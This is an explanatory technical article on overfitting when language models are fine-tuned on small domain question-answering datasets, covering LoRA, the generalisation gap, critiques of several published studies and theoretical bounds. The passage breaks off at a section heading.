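# Overfitting when language models are fine-tuned on small domain question-answering datasets

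## How a language model is fine-tuned on domain questions, and what the gap measures

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its answers depend on its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and even a small model has around a hundred million of them. Specialists often train a model further on question-answer pairs so that it can answer questions about their field, but they rarely have more than a few hundred pairs. Even a small model can memorize that many answers. Overfitting occurs when training continues to improve the model's answers to those questions but makes its answers to new ones worse.

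### Pretraining, full fine-tuning and LoRA

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, and it uses a large body of general text rather than task examples. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained BERT on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens, hid most of those, and trained the model to predict the originals. Nobody has to write questions or mark answers, because the text supplies the correct predictions. The models behind today's chatbots instead learn to predict the next token, which the text also supplies. Both kinds of model learn grammar and many facts this way.

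Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on examples of one task. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, and the smaller version of BERT has 110 million of them, all starting from their pretrained values. This takes much less computation than pretraining. Devlin and colleagues ran three epochs (passes through all the training examples) over roughly 100,000 questions, and a comparable run takes about half an hour on a single specialised processor.

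LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes far fewer numbers. Most of a model's parameters sit in weight matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each chosen matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and add a trainable product to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is a small number the developer picks before training. $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at random values, so $BA$ is zero at first and training begins from exactly the pretrained model.

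A 768 × 768 matrix in the smaller BERT holds 589,824 weights. With $r = 8$, LoRA instead trains 768 × 8 weights in $B$ and 8 × 768 in $A$, a total of 12,288, or about 2% as many. Applying LoRA to two matrices in each of 12 layers gives 294,912 trainable weights. This is consistent with the 0.3 million that Hu and colleagues report for RoBERTa-base, a retrained relative of BERT, compared with 125 million under full fine-tuning.

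LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning, but that alone doesn't show that it prevents overfitting. With 300 training questions, 294,912 trainable numbers is still close to a thousand per question. Hu and colleagues designed the method to save memory and storage, and they point out that raising $r$ brings it roughly back to the flexibility of full fine-tuning. Only experiments can show whether the restriction helps on new questions.

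### Answering from a passage and answering from memory

In extractive question answering, the model gets a question and a passage, and answers by marking the start and end of a span in the passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the best-known dataset of this kind, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*), from Wikipedia. One of its passages explains that precipitation "falls under gravity". The question asks what causes precipitation to fall, and the correct answer is the word "gravity" at that position in the passage.

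Ram, Kirstain and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Question Answering by Pretraining Span Selection*, set out the standard method. The model reads the question and the passage as one sequence and produces a vector $x_i$ for every token $i$ (768 numbers long in the smaller BERT). Fine-tuning adds two new vectors of the same length, $s$ for starts and $e$ for ends. The dot product $x_i \cdot s$, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, scores token $i$ as a possible start. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

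$$P(\text{start}=i) = \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot s)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j \cdot s)}$$

The model scores end positions the same way, with $e$ in place of $s$. It then picks the start and end with the highest combined score, considering only pairs in which the end does not come before the start. A passage of 150 tokens has 11,325 such pairs, so a random guess is nearly always wrong.

Training needs a measure of how far off the model is. For one question whose correct span runs from $a$ to $b$, the cross-entropy loss is

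$$L = -\log P(\text{start}=a) - \log P(\text{end}=b)$$

Suppose the model gives the correct start a probability of 0.8 and the correct end 0.5. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.22 + 0.69 = 0.91. If both probabilities are 0.99, the loss drops to 0.02. It keeps dropping as the probabilities approach 1. This matters for small datasets because training keeps changing the parameters to reduce the loss even after the model marks every training span correctly. Confident mistakes also add a lot to the loss. For example, a probability of 0.001 on the correct start adds 6.9. Validation loss, the average loss on questions kept out of training, can therefore rise while the number of correct answers stays the same.

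The vectors $s$ and $e$ add only 1,536 numbers to the model, but they start at random values. Two training runs on the same questions can therefore end with different weights if they use different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in each run.

Closed-book question answering takes the passage away. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, introduced the name, by analogy with a student who must memorise the material before an exam. A span-marking model like BERT cannot do the task in this form, since it has no text to mark. The model has to write the answer out token by token, from what its parameters hold. The loss is again a negative log-probability, now summed over the tokens $y_t$ of the correct answer to question $x$:

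$$L = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens that come before $y_t$.

Questions are much harder for a model to answer closed-book than with the original passage. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tested small models whose pretraining text is fully public on SQuAD questions. On questions whose answers appeared in that text, a 2.2-billion-parameter model got about 23% right closed-book and 78% with the passage, as judged by a second language model. On questions whose answers Gu and colleagues could not find there, a 1.9-billion-parameter model working closed-book matched the reference answer 1.5% of the time.

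A poor score on new questions means different things for extractive and closed-book models. An extractive model is given a passage that contains the answer, so fine-tuning can teach it a skill, finding the relevant phrase, that carries over to other passages. Closed-book training on one fact may not help with another. A model that has learned the tightening torque for one bolt cannot work out the torque for a different bolt if it never saw the figure. Its score on new questions can therefore be low because it lacks the facts, even if it has not overfitted.

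### The three sets, the gap and overfitting

To find out how a model handles new questions, its developers have to keep some out of training. They usually divide the data into three sets, using the training set to adjust the parameters, the validation set to choose settings or a stopping point, and the test set to measure the final result. Held-out accuracy is the share of questions outside the training set that the model answers correctly, so the term covers both the validation and the test set. Rajpurkar and colleagues divided SQuAD by article, with 80% for training and 10% for each of the other sets, so no test question comes from an article the model trained on.

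The generalisation gap is a subtraction:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy on training questions} - \text{accuracy on new questions from the same source}$$

*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) uses this definition, with test accuracy as the second term. Test accuracy is always an estimate because, as the online textbook D2L explains in its chapter *Generalization*, the true value is an average over every question the source could ever produce, which nobody can compute. The definition covers only questions from the same source, so the gap does not measure distribution shift, which occurs when users later ask different kinds of questions from those in the dataset.

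When a model is fine-tuned on a small dataset, it can reach the point of answering every training question correctly. The gap is then just 100 minus its held-out accuracy, so a gap of 30 points means only that held-out accuracy is 70%. D2L makes the same observation in terms of error rates, and adds that the best deep learning models often do far better on training data than on held-out data.

Overfitting is a claim about direction. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes the typical course: held-out performance improves at first, peaks, and then degrades while training performance goes on rising. D2L uses the word more loosely, for any training error well below the validation error. With a few hundred questions the loose sense is close to useless, because nearly every fine-tuned model would qualify. The stricter one needs a record of held-out performance over time. Here are two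 invented models, with accuracy in per cent:

| Epoch | Model A, training | Model A, held-out | Model A, gap | Model B, training | Model B, held-out | Model B, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 44 | 4 | 66 | 63 | 3 |
| 2 | 71 | 54 | 17 | 85 | 74 | 11 |
| 3 | 88 | 59 | 29 | 94 | 78 | 16 |
| 5 | 98 | 61 | 37 | 99 | 75 | 24 |
| 10 | 100 | 62 | 38 | 100 | 70 | 30 |

Model A ends with the larger gap, 38 points, but has not overfitted by this measure because its held-out accuracy never falls. Model B has overfitted since epoch 3, losing 8 points of held-out accuracy while its training accuracy rose. It still has the smaller gap and, even after overfitting, is the better model to use. A reader who saw only the last row could not tell which model had overfitted.

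The obvious remedy for Model B is to keep the version from epoch 3, but 78% is then no longer a fair estimate, because the developer chose that epoch for its high score. *Deep Learning with Python* calls this an information leak, because each choice based on the validation set fits the model a little more closely to that set, even though the model never trains on it directly. The test set can still provide a fair estimate afterwards, as long as nobody has used it to make choices.

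A dataset of 200 questions is hard to split into three usefully large sets. A common substitute is $K$-fold cross-validation, which cuts the data into $K$ parts, trains $K$ times with a different part held out each time, and averages the results. *COVID-QA* (Möller, Reina and colleagues, 2020) used five-fold cross-validation on its dataset of questions about COVID-19 research.

### Why domain datasets are small

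SQuAD has 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers $9 an hour to write them. The workers were asked to spend four minutes on each paragraph and write up to five questions about it. At that rate, 23,215 paragraphs would take roughly 1,550 hours and $14,000, not counting platform fees and the second round of answers collected for checking. The workers didn't need to know the articles' subjects.

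Specialist text requires expert annotators, because whoever writes a question has to understand the passage. Möller and colleagues recruited 15 volunteers, all with at least a master's degree in biomedical sciences, who produced 2,019 question-answer pairs on 147 articles. The physician who led them checked every pair. The articles averaged more than 6,000 tokens, compared with about 150 for a SQuAD passage.

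CovidQA, a different dataset with almost the same name, is much smaller. Tang, Nogueira and colleagues (2020), in *Rapidly Bootstrapping a Question Answering Dataset for COVID-19*, took about 23 hours to produce 124 pairs, or about eleven minutes a pair, compared with under one minute at SQuAD's pace. This figure understates the work involved, because the annotators (mostly computer scientists) started from tables of answers that volunteers with medical training had already curated. Tang and colleagues consider the dataset too small to train on and offer it as a test set.

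TechQA, a technical-support dataset, is small even though its questions came from existing forum posts. For *The TechQA Dataset* (2019), Chakravarti, Castelli and colleagues collected 276,968 questions that users had posted on IBM forums. Only 15,918 had an accepted answer with a link to an official support document and passed the other automatic filters. Annotators, most of them without a technical background, then matched the accepted answers to passages in the documents and discarded any that did not fit. They trained for two weeks before they began, according to *Automatic Dataset Generation for Knowledge Intensive Question Answering Tasks* (2025). The released dataset has 600 questions for training, 310 for development and 490 for testing. Of the training questions, 150 have no answer in the documents supplied.

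Software can write the questions instead. Saikh, Sahoo and colleagues (2021), in *COVIDRead*, generated more than 100,000 question-answer pairs this way from the abstracts of COVID-19 papers, and people checked only some of them. When the team graded a sample of 1,000 questions, 35% were clear and grammatical, 40% had minor faults, and 25% were incomplete or made no sense. Training on data this noisy makes overfitting more likely.

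A team that wants questions it can trust mostly writes them by hand, which limits the size of the dataset. Ram and colleagues estimate that an in-house team can realistically produce a couple of hundred training examples. One dataset on bridge design is about that size, with 226 questions.

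## Reports from systems trained on a few hundred to about a thousand questions

### The bridge-design system

The 226 bridge questions come from Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Question answering system of bridge design specification based on large language model*. They wanted a system that would find answers for engineers in the Chinese design standard for highway bridges and culverts, but covered only one chapter to keep the cost down. The system extracts each answer from a passage of up to 474 tokens, with each Chinese character counted as one token.

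Zhang and colleagues randomly divided the questions into 200 for training, 20 for validation and 6 for testing, and tried three training schemes. For two of them, they fine-tuned a Chinese version of BERT, once in full and once with LoRA. For the other, they built a smaller model with 3 layers instead of BERT's 12, pretrained it on 275,596 news items by BERT's method of predicting hidden words, and then fine-tuned all of its parameters on the bridge questions.

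| Scheme | Trainable parameters | Epochs | Training accuracy (%) | Validation accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning of BERT | 102.3 million | 28 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LoRA on BERT | 3.58 million | 25 | 100 | 90 | 67 |
| Home-built model, full fine-tuning | 17.3 million | 500 | 100 | 70 | 67 |

A score of 67% on the six test questions is four correct answers. On the validation set, the LoRA model answered 18 of 20 questions correctly and the home-built model answered 14.

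Full fine-tuning of BERT was the only scheme with no gap, so these results don't show that full fine-tuning causes one. It also had by far the most capacity to memorise, with over 500,000 trainable parameters per training question compared with about 18,000 for LoRA. If the number of trainable parameters alone determined overfitting, fully fine-tuned BERT should have done worst on new questions, but it answered all 26 correctly.

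That isn't strong evidence in its favour either, because six test questions leave a very wide margin of error, and a random split of questions on one chapter can put questions about the same passage in both the training and test sets. The accuracies also cover only one epoch per scheme. They show that two of the models had a gap, but not that either had overfitted.

### Testing the explanations for the bridge results

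Zhang and colleagues attribute LoRA's weaker result to the small dataset and the fine-tuning method. They attribute the home-built model's result to the small dataset and the quality of the pretraining.

Dataset size cannot explain the differences between the schemes, because each had 200 training questions. LoRA might still have caught up if trained on 1,000 questions, and Zhang and colleagues suggest a larger dataset as a remedy, but they would have had to train on datasets of several sizes to find out.

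The fine-tuning method is a better candidate, since LoRA and full fine-tuning started from the same pretrained BERT, but their setups differed in other ways too. Full fine-tuning ran on TensorFlow 2.10 under Windows, with the model from Hugging Face's software library. LoRA ran on TensorFlow 2.16 under Linux, with the model from Keras NLP. LoRA also ran for 25 epochs instead of 28, though three epochs seem unlikely to matter much when both models had already learned every training question.

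More seriously, the published code has a variable for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, but gives no value for it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the two schemes used the same rate. LoRA often needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, and a poor choice could have reduced LoRA's accuracy on new questions even though it still fitted the training set.

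Chance could also have affected the results. Zhang and colleagues report only one run per scheme, and so only one random seed. They don't say whether all three schemes used the same six test questions or each run drew its own random split.

They also tried freezing BERT completely and training only the output layer, which left 1,536 trainable numbers. They report that this performed poorly but give no figures, so the result isn't enough to show that accuracy on new questions rises as more of BERT is free to change. The frozen model may have failed on the training questions as well, which would mean it was too restricted to learn the task, the opposite of overfitting.

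Weak pretraining could plausibly explain why the home-built model did badly. It was pretrained on only a few hundred thousand news items, and the 500 epochs of fine-tuning are consistent with a weak starting point. But the model was also about a sixth of BERT's size, with a quarter of its layers, and a model that small might have done just as badly even with excellent pretraining. To separate the two causes, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to pretrain a model of BERT's size on their news items, or fine-tune a small model already pretrained on much more text.

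They saved the model's weights after every epoch and reported results at epochs 28, 25 and 500, but gave no rule for choosing these epochs. The caption "the first 28 epochs" on one of their plots suggests that training may have continued longer. The test result is a fair estimate only if they chose the epochs without looking at it.

The paper doesn't make clear whether test results were used to choose the epoch, which could matter with so few questions. A model that answers 80% of such questions correctly on average has about a 26% chance of getting any particular six all correct. Choosing among 28 saved versions gives it more than one chance at a perfect score, although neighbouring versions will mostly give the same answers. Choosing epochs this way would have inflated the scores of LoRA and the home-built model too, so it could explain the perfect score more easily than the difference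 between the schemes.

### A mathematics model that did overfit

Some recent reports include held-out results recorded throughout training. *Fine-Tuning BERT for Domain-Specific Question Answering* (2025) describes extractive models for a university. Across the models, validation loss began to rise after about four epochs while training loss kept falling.

Baral, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models*, collected 671 problems from a mathematics competition at Northern Kentucky University and had a large model, DeepSeek-R1, write worked solutions. They then used LoRA to train a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to reproduce the solutions that reached the right answer. They split the problems by year, with 2011–2021 for training, 2022–2023 for validation and 2024–2025 for testing.

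| Iteration | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.210 | 0.374 |
| 400 | 0.054 | 0.555 |
| 600 | 0.014 | 0.616 |
| 800 | 0.013 | 0.787 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.826 |

This is overfitting in the strict sense, at least as measured by loss, because validation loss more than doubled after iteration 200 while training loss fell almost to zero. It began early, after roughly two passes through the training years (200 iterations of four problems each). LoRA did not prevent it, even though it trained only 0.15% as many parameters as the model contains.

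The effect on correct answers is harder to judge because Baral and colleagues did not measure accuracy on held-out problems alone. They report 64.7% accuracy before fine-tuning, an average of 69.4% after 200 iterations and 67.6% after 1,000, on 651 problems that include those from the training years.

The last figure is also strangely low. A training loss of 0.004 means that the model gave the tokens of the training solutions probabilities very close to 1. If it could reproduce those solutions when asked, it should have got most of the training problems right, and those come from 11 of the 15 years. The evaluation may have differed from training in some way. Baral and colleagues attribute roughly 40% of the failures to formatting, which might partly explain the low figure.

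MATH-500, a separate benchmark, is a cleaner test because none of its problems were in the training set. The models trained for 200 iterations averaged 73.1% on it, compared with 70.1% for the original model. Brief fine-tuning on a few hundred problems therefore seems to have helped slightly with new ones.

### Indirect answers and the majority class

People often answer yes-or-no questions indirectly. For example, someone asked if they are hungry might reply "Just black coffee for me", meaning no. In *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian*, Winkler, Blaschke and Plank (2026) trained models to sort such replies into six categories: yes, no, conditional yes, neither, other, and lacking context. The model chooses a label instead of marking a span of text or writing an answer.

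One study used 615 hand-labeled English examples, plus 1,500 examples that GPT-4o-mini wrote and labeled in each of three languages. It held out 20% of each dataset as a development set for validation and fine-tuned three multilingual relatives of BERT (mBERT, mDeBERTa and XLM-R) with three random seeds each.

Accuracy dropped from training to validation data by an average of 6 points for mBERT and 8 points for the other two models. Winkler and colleagues treat the size of this gap as the degree of overfitting, but a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean more overfitting. When they trained XLM-R on the hand-labelled examples, the gap was 4.4 points and validation accuracy was 45.5%. When they trained it on the generated English examples, the gap rose to 7.9 points, but validation accuracy was also higher, at 62.4%. They also stopped training early to limit overfitting, so the models may never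 have reached the stage where validation accuracy falls.

Their comparison of dataset sizes is more useful. They cut the generated English dataset from 1,500 examples to 615 and trained all three models on both versions:

| Model | Gap with 615 examples (points) | Gap with 1,500 examples (points) |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| mDeBERTa | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| XLM-R | 12.4 | 7.9 |

The gap was smaller with more examples every time. This is only suggestive, because the smaller dataset also had a different mix of labels, and Winkler and colleagues picked training settings separately for each dataset. Training accuracy on the smaller dataset also varied a lot between seeds, with standard deviations of 6 to 9 points.

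The test results show why accuracy can mislead even when the questions are new. The test set has 438 hand-labelled examples from film subtitles, and 183 are labelled "yes", so a program that always answers "yes" would score 41.8%. No model in the main experiment beat that in any language. The best, XLM-R trained on the hand-labelled English examples, scored 41.3% on the German test.

A model can get close to 41.8% accuracy by mostly predicting the most common label, without learning much about indirect answers. To detect this, Winkler and colleagues also report macro F1. A label's F1 combines the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct with the share of the label's true cases that the model finds. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The program that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 58.9 on that label and zero on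 the other five, so its macro F1 is just 9.8.

Accuracy and macro F1 can rank models in opposite orders. The XLM-R model with 41.3% accuracy had a macro F1 of 15.1. Another XLM-R model, trained on the generated Bavarian examples, had 22.4% accuracy on the same German test but a macro F1 of 21.6. It matched the most common label less often but was better at distinguishing between labels, though both models performed poorly.

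On a simpler version of the task, with only "yes" and "no" examples, mBERT scored 74.4% on the validation set after training on hand-labelled examples. This was only 1.2 percentage points above the 73.2% it would have scored by always choosing the more common answer.

Winkler and colleagues attribute the poor test results to overfitting, but their data suggest other causes too. XLM-R fell from 62.4% on generated English validation examples to 32.9% on the English film subtitles. That drop is much larger than the 7.9-point gap between training and validation, and it coincides with a change in the source of the examples. "Yes" accounts for 27% of the generated English examples and 42% of the test set. Many of the training labels were also wrong. When Winkler and colleagues checked 100 generated examples in each language, they agreed with 65% of the English labels, 55% of the Bavarian and 45%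 of the German. A model that learned these labels could generalise well to other generated examples and still do badly on the film subtitles.

Adding 5,930 examples from another hand-labelled dataset to the original 615 raised mBERT's accuracy on the English test from 34.0% to 46.3%, above the "yes" baseline.

### Two systems that had to learn facts

A model can also achieve high accuracy on held-out questions without having learned the material. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, on questions about a software library called Lamini. The dataset had 1,260 question-answer pairs, with a test subset of 140. They trained the model with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to save memory.

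GPT-4 judged about 82% of the model's test answers correct, although nearly half of those contained extra details. However, the test questions closely resembled the training questions, with an average similarity of 0.89 to the nearest training question on a scale where 1 means a near-perfect match.

Porwal and colleagues then checked what the model had learned about 39 functions and settings in the library. The name makes the purpose clear for 23 of these, such as `cancel_job`, while the other 16 have less helpful names, such as `test_cache`. The model had to describe each function, name it when given a task, pick it out from a list of similar names, and recognise that it resembles a function in another company's software. Each function went on to the next test only if the model passed the previous one.

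| Test | Passed, guessable names (of 23) | Passed, other names (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the function | 20 | 3 |
| Name it for a given task | 9 | 0 |
| Pick it out from similar names | 1 | 0 |
| Compare it with another company's function | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the most informative. The model could usually describe a function if its name was a good clue, and rarely could otherwise, so it was probably guessing from the names. The later rows may make the model look worse than it was, because a function it got wrong in an early test was left out of the others. Even so, a developer who saw only the 82% would have badly overestimated how well the model knew the library.

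Elgedawy, Danciu and colleagues (2024) provide much less evidence in *Dynamic Question-Answering of Clinical Documents using Retrieval Augmented Generation*. Their main system searches hospital notes for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, but they also fine-tuned a smaller model, Wizard Vicuna 7B, with QLoRA on 1,250 question-answer pairs from intensive-care records. They call the results "notably suboptimal" and suggest that the pairs may not have been varied enough for the model to learn complex patterns.

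That might be right, but Elgedawy and colleagues don't report the fine-tuned model's accuracy on either training or new questions. Without its accuracy on the training questions, we can't tell whether the model memorised the pairs and failed to generalise, or never learned them. Their sample output suggests a different fault. When asked about one patient's symptoms, the model seems to have responded with more questions about other patients. Badly formatted training data could cause that as easily as too little data.

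The comparison with the main system doesn't help either, because that system used a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, and could read the relevant notes. Its advantage could come from the model, the notes, or both. Its accuracy scores also come from sets of five questions.

### What one system can show

A report on one system can disprove a general rule. Baral and colleagues found that LoRA does not always prevent overfitting, and one clear loss curve is enough to show this. Showing why one system did better than another takes more evidence. Teams building a working product tend to change the model, the software and the training settings together, then keep whatever works best. This is sensible for building a product, but it leaves no way to tell which change mattered.

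Repeating the bridge study properly would take little compute. Training for 28 epochs on 200 questions means processing 5,600 examples, compared with roughly 300,000 in BERT's original fine-tuning on SQuAD. Researchers could run LoRA and full fine-tuning in the same software, try several learning rates for each, choose the epoch by validation loss, and repeat each run with different random seeds. Five-fold cross-validation, with all questions about a passage kept in the same fold, would also test on all 226 questions instead of six.

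## Theory: why a large model can fit a few hundred questions exactly and still answer new ones

All three models in the bridge study fitted their training questions perfectly, and one of them also got every new question right. Under traditional statistical theory, all three should have done badly on new questions, because they had thousands of trainable parameters per training question. Theorists have spent a decade studying why models with so many parameters often do well on new questions anyway.

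### Perfect training accuracy proves very little

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. That left nothing to learn, since a picture of a frog was as likely to carry the label "truck" as "frog". They then trained the same networks with the same settings as before. These are the results for one of them, which has 1.65 million parameters:

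| Training labels | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100 | 86–89 |
| Random | 100 | 10 |

Guessing also scores 10%. A model with 100% training accuracy can therefore have a test accuracy that is 11 points lower or 90 points lower. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor, so training speed is also a weak indicator of the gap.

A small network can memorise a small dataset. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ inputs of $d$ numbers each. For 200 inputs of 768 numbers (the length of the vectors in the smaller BERT), that is 1,168 parameters, a tiny fraction of BERT's.

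A good explanation of why a network generalises has to involve the particular labels and how they relate to the data. For a fine-tuned language model, it also has to involve what the model learned in pretraining. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why it isn't enough to say that training reaches only the simple functions among those a network could represent. If the reachable functions were simple as a group, the network would have failed to fit the random labels. Penalties on large weights don't explain the result either, because the networks generalised nearly as well without them.

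### A guarantee from counting models

The simplest mathematical guarantee comes from counting the models that training could produce. The set of these models, $H$, is finite because a computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits.

Start with a single model, chosen before anyone looks at the $n$ training questions. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how lucky it can get. The chance that its accuracy on those questions exceeds its true accuracy by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. But training picks a model because it does well on these questions, so the guarantee has to hold for every model in $H$ at once. Adding up the chances gives at most $|H|e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the bound:

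$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the examples below use $\delta = 0.05$. The gap is a fraction, so 0.1 means 10 percentage points.

With only one model, $\ln|H|$ is zero, and 200 questions give a bound of 0.087. This applies to a fresh test set, which is why 200 test questions can guarantee this bound when the same number of training questions cannot.

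Full fine-tuning of the smaller BERT adjusts 110 million parameters of 32 bits each, so there are $2^{3{,}520{,}000{,}000}$ possible models and $\ln|H|$ is about 2.44 billion. With $n = 200$, the bound is about 2,500. No gap can exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out (theorists call it "vacuous"). Lowering it to 10 points would require 122 billion questions.

An empty bound isn't evidence that the model will overfit. The bound covers every model that training could produce, including those trained on random labels, and some of those have enormous gaps between training and test error. A useful bound has to cover a smaller set of models.

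The bound also requires the questions to be independent draws from one source. Domain datasets often have several questions on the same passage, so 200 questions may carry less information than 200 independent ones would.

### Better pretraining leaves less to learn

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found a much smaller set. They wrote the model's parameters as

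$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the pretrained values, $z$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and $P$ is a random projection that turns those $d$ numbers into a change to every parameter. They drew $P$ once and kept it fixed, so training could adjust only $z$. The model could then move in just $d$ random directions away from its pretrained state. In the version behind the figures below, a few of the $d$ numbers set how strongly each layer changes.

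"Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" defines the intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of directions in parameter space, $d$, needed to reach 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. One of its tasks is MRPC, which has 3,668 training pairs and asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million parameters but needed only 207 directions on this task.

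This makes the bound far smaller. With 200 directions at 16 bits each, $|H|$ is $2^{3{,}200}$ and $\ln|H|$ is about 2,218. The table applies the same calculation to the measured dimensions of other models:

| What training can adjust | Bound at $n = 200$ | Bound at $n = 3{,}668$ |
|---|---|---|
| 110 million parameters, 32 bits | 2,470 | 577 |
| 1,608 directions (BERT-Base on MRPC) | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| 896 directions (RoBERTa-Base on MRPC) | 5.0 | 1.2 |
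| 200 directions (roughly RoBERTa-Large on MRPC) | 2.4 | 0.55 |

Only the last figure in the last row is informative, and a guarantee that the gap is under 55 points isn't much use. To guarantee a gap under 10 points with 200 directions, a developer would need about 111,000 questions, slightly more than SQuAD contains.

Two hundred questions are too few to rule out memorisation. With 3,200 bits, we can specify only $2^{3{,}200}$ models, but there are $2^{3{,}668}$ ways to answer 3,668 yes-or-no questions, so the models cannot fit most sets of random answers. Fitting the true answers to that many questions is therefore evidence of more than memorisation. But there are only $2^{200}$ ways to answer 200 yes-or-no questions, so 3,200 bits are more than enough to memorise the answers. The same is true of extractive questions. Picking one of the 11,325 possible spans in a 150-token passage takes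 about 13.5 bits, so the answers to 200 questions would fit into about 2,700 bits.

The dimension was lower with more pretraining. RoBERTa-Base is about the same size as BERT-Base but had much more pretraining, and it required 896 directions, compared with 1,608 for BERT-Base. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the dimension of six tasks every 10,000 updates. The dimension kept falling, although pretraining did not include those tasks. It seems that a better-pretrained model already contains most of what a task requires, and fine-tuning has to add only a short description of the rest.

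They also found that a lower dimension was correlated with higher held-out accuracy and a smaller gap, but longer pretraining could cause all three. Their measure of the gap also works poorly for very small datasets. It divides the ordinary gap by the model's held-out error rate, so it always equals 1 once the model answers every training question correctly.

Two other cautions apply. About two-thirds of MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" is right about two-thirds of the time, which is much of the way to the 90% threshold. The bound also covers only models trained within the random directions. Ordinary fine-tuning can change the weights in any direction, and Aghajanyan and colleagues say nobody had shown that it stays within such a small space.

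### When fine-tuning barely changes the features

Counting shows that a small change can be enough to learn a task, but not why ordinary fine-tuning would make a small change or why that change would help with new questions. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) proposes a mechanism.

Let $f(x)$ be the model's output on question $x$, for example its score for the answer "yes". The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists how much that output would change if each parameter moved slightly. A training step on another question, $x'$, moves the parameters along $\nabla f(x')$. If the step is small, the output on $x$ changes by roughly

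$$-\eta\,\chi\,K(x,x'), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\chi$ measures how wrong the model was on $x'$. The quantity $K$, called the kernel, acts as a measure of similarity. Training on one question changes the answer to another only as far as the model treats the two as alike.

If the gradients stay nearly the same throughout fine-tuning, pretraining fixes $K$. The final model is then the pretrained model plus a weighted sum of similarities to the training questions, and fine-tuning sets only the coefficients of that sum. With 200 yes-or-no questions there are 200 coefficients, however many parameters the model has.

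Those weights can still be enough to fit all 200 answers exactly. The model's answers to new questions then depend on $K$. If pretraining produced a reasonable measure of how similar questions are, fitting the training set moves the answers to new questions toward the correct ones.

Learning the answer to one question also pushes the model's answers to similar questions towards it. This helps when similar questions have similar answers, as in judging whether a review is favourable. It could do harm in closed-book answering, where learning the tightening torque for one bolt would push the answer for a similar bolt towards the same figure, which may be wrong.

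Malladi and colleagues tested the idea with RoBERTa-base on 14 classification tasks, using 16 or 64 training examples per class. They compared real fine-tuning with the predictions of a fixed-kernel model. On a film-review task with 64 examples per class, fine-tuning scored 89.7% and the kernel model 89.2%. On a task that sorts questions by type, the scores were 93.2% and 77.8%, so fine-tuning must have done something the kernel model leaves out.

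Of the 14 tasks, 8 consistently showed kernel behaviour. The team set the thresholds by hand, and one of them is lenient because a linear approximation of the model only has to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

The wording of the task mattered a lot. The kernel worked best when the team turned each task into the fill-in-the-blank format of pretraining, for example by adding "It was ___." after a review and comparing the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". Their theorem requires this format because it assumes that a large enough pretrained model would already solve the task almost perfectly, so that $\chi$ starts near zero and the weights need to change very little. A randomly initialized output layer cannot meet this condition.

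For that reason, the theorem doesn't cover the standard extractive method, whose vectors $s$ and $e$ start at random. A model that writes its answers in words is closer to the required format, but it won't start out nearly correct on facts it has never seen. The theory also covers only the early part of training, so it explains little of what happens over the home-built bridge model's 500 epochs.

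If full fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour, LoRA with a large enough rank has almost the same kernel, because random projections roughly preserve dot products. The two methods should then generalise about equally well, so LoRA's small number of trainable parameters would not make it less prone to overfitting than full fine-tuning.

### When a random output layer damages the features

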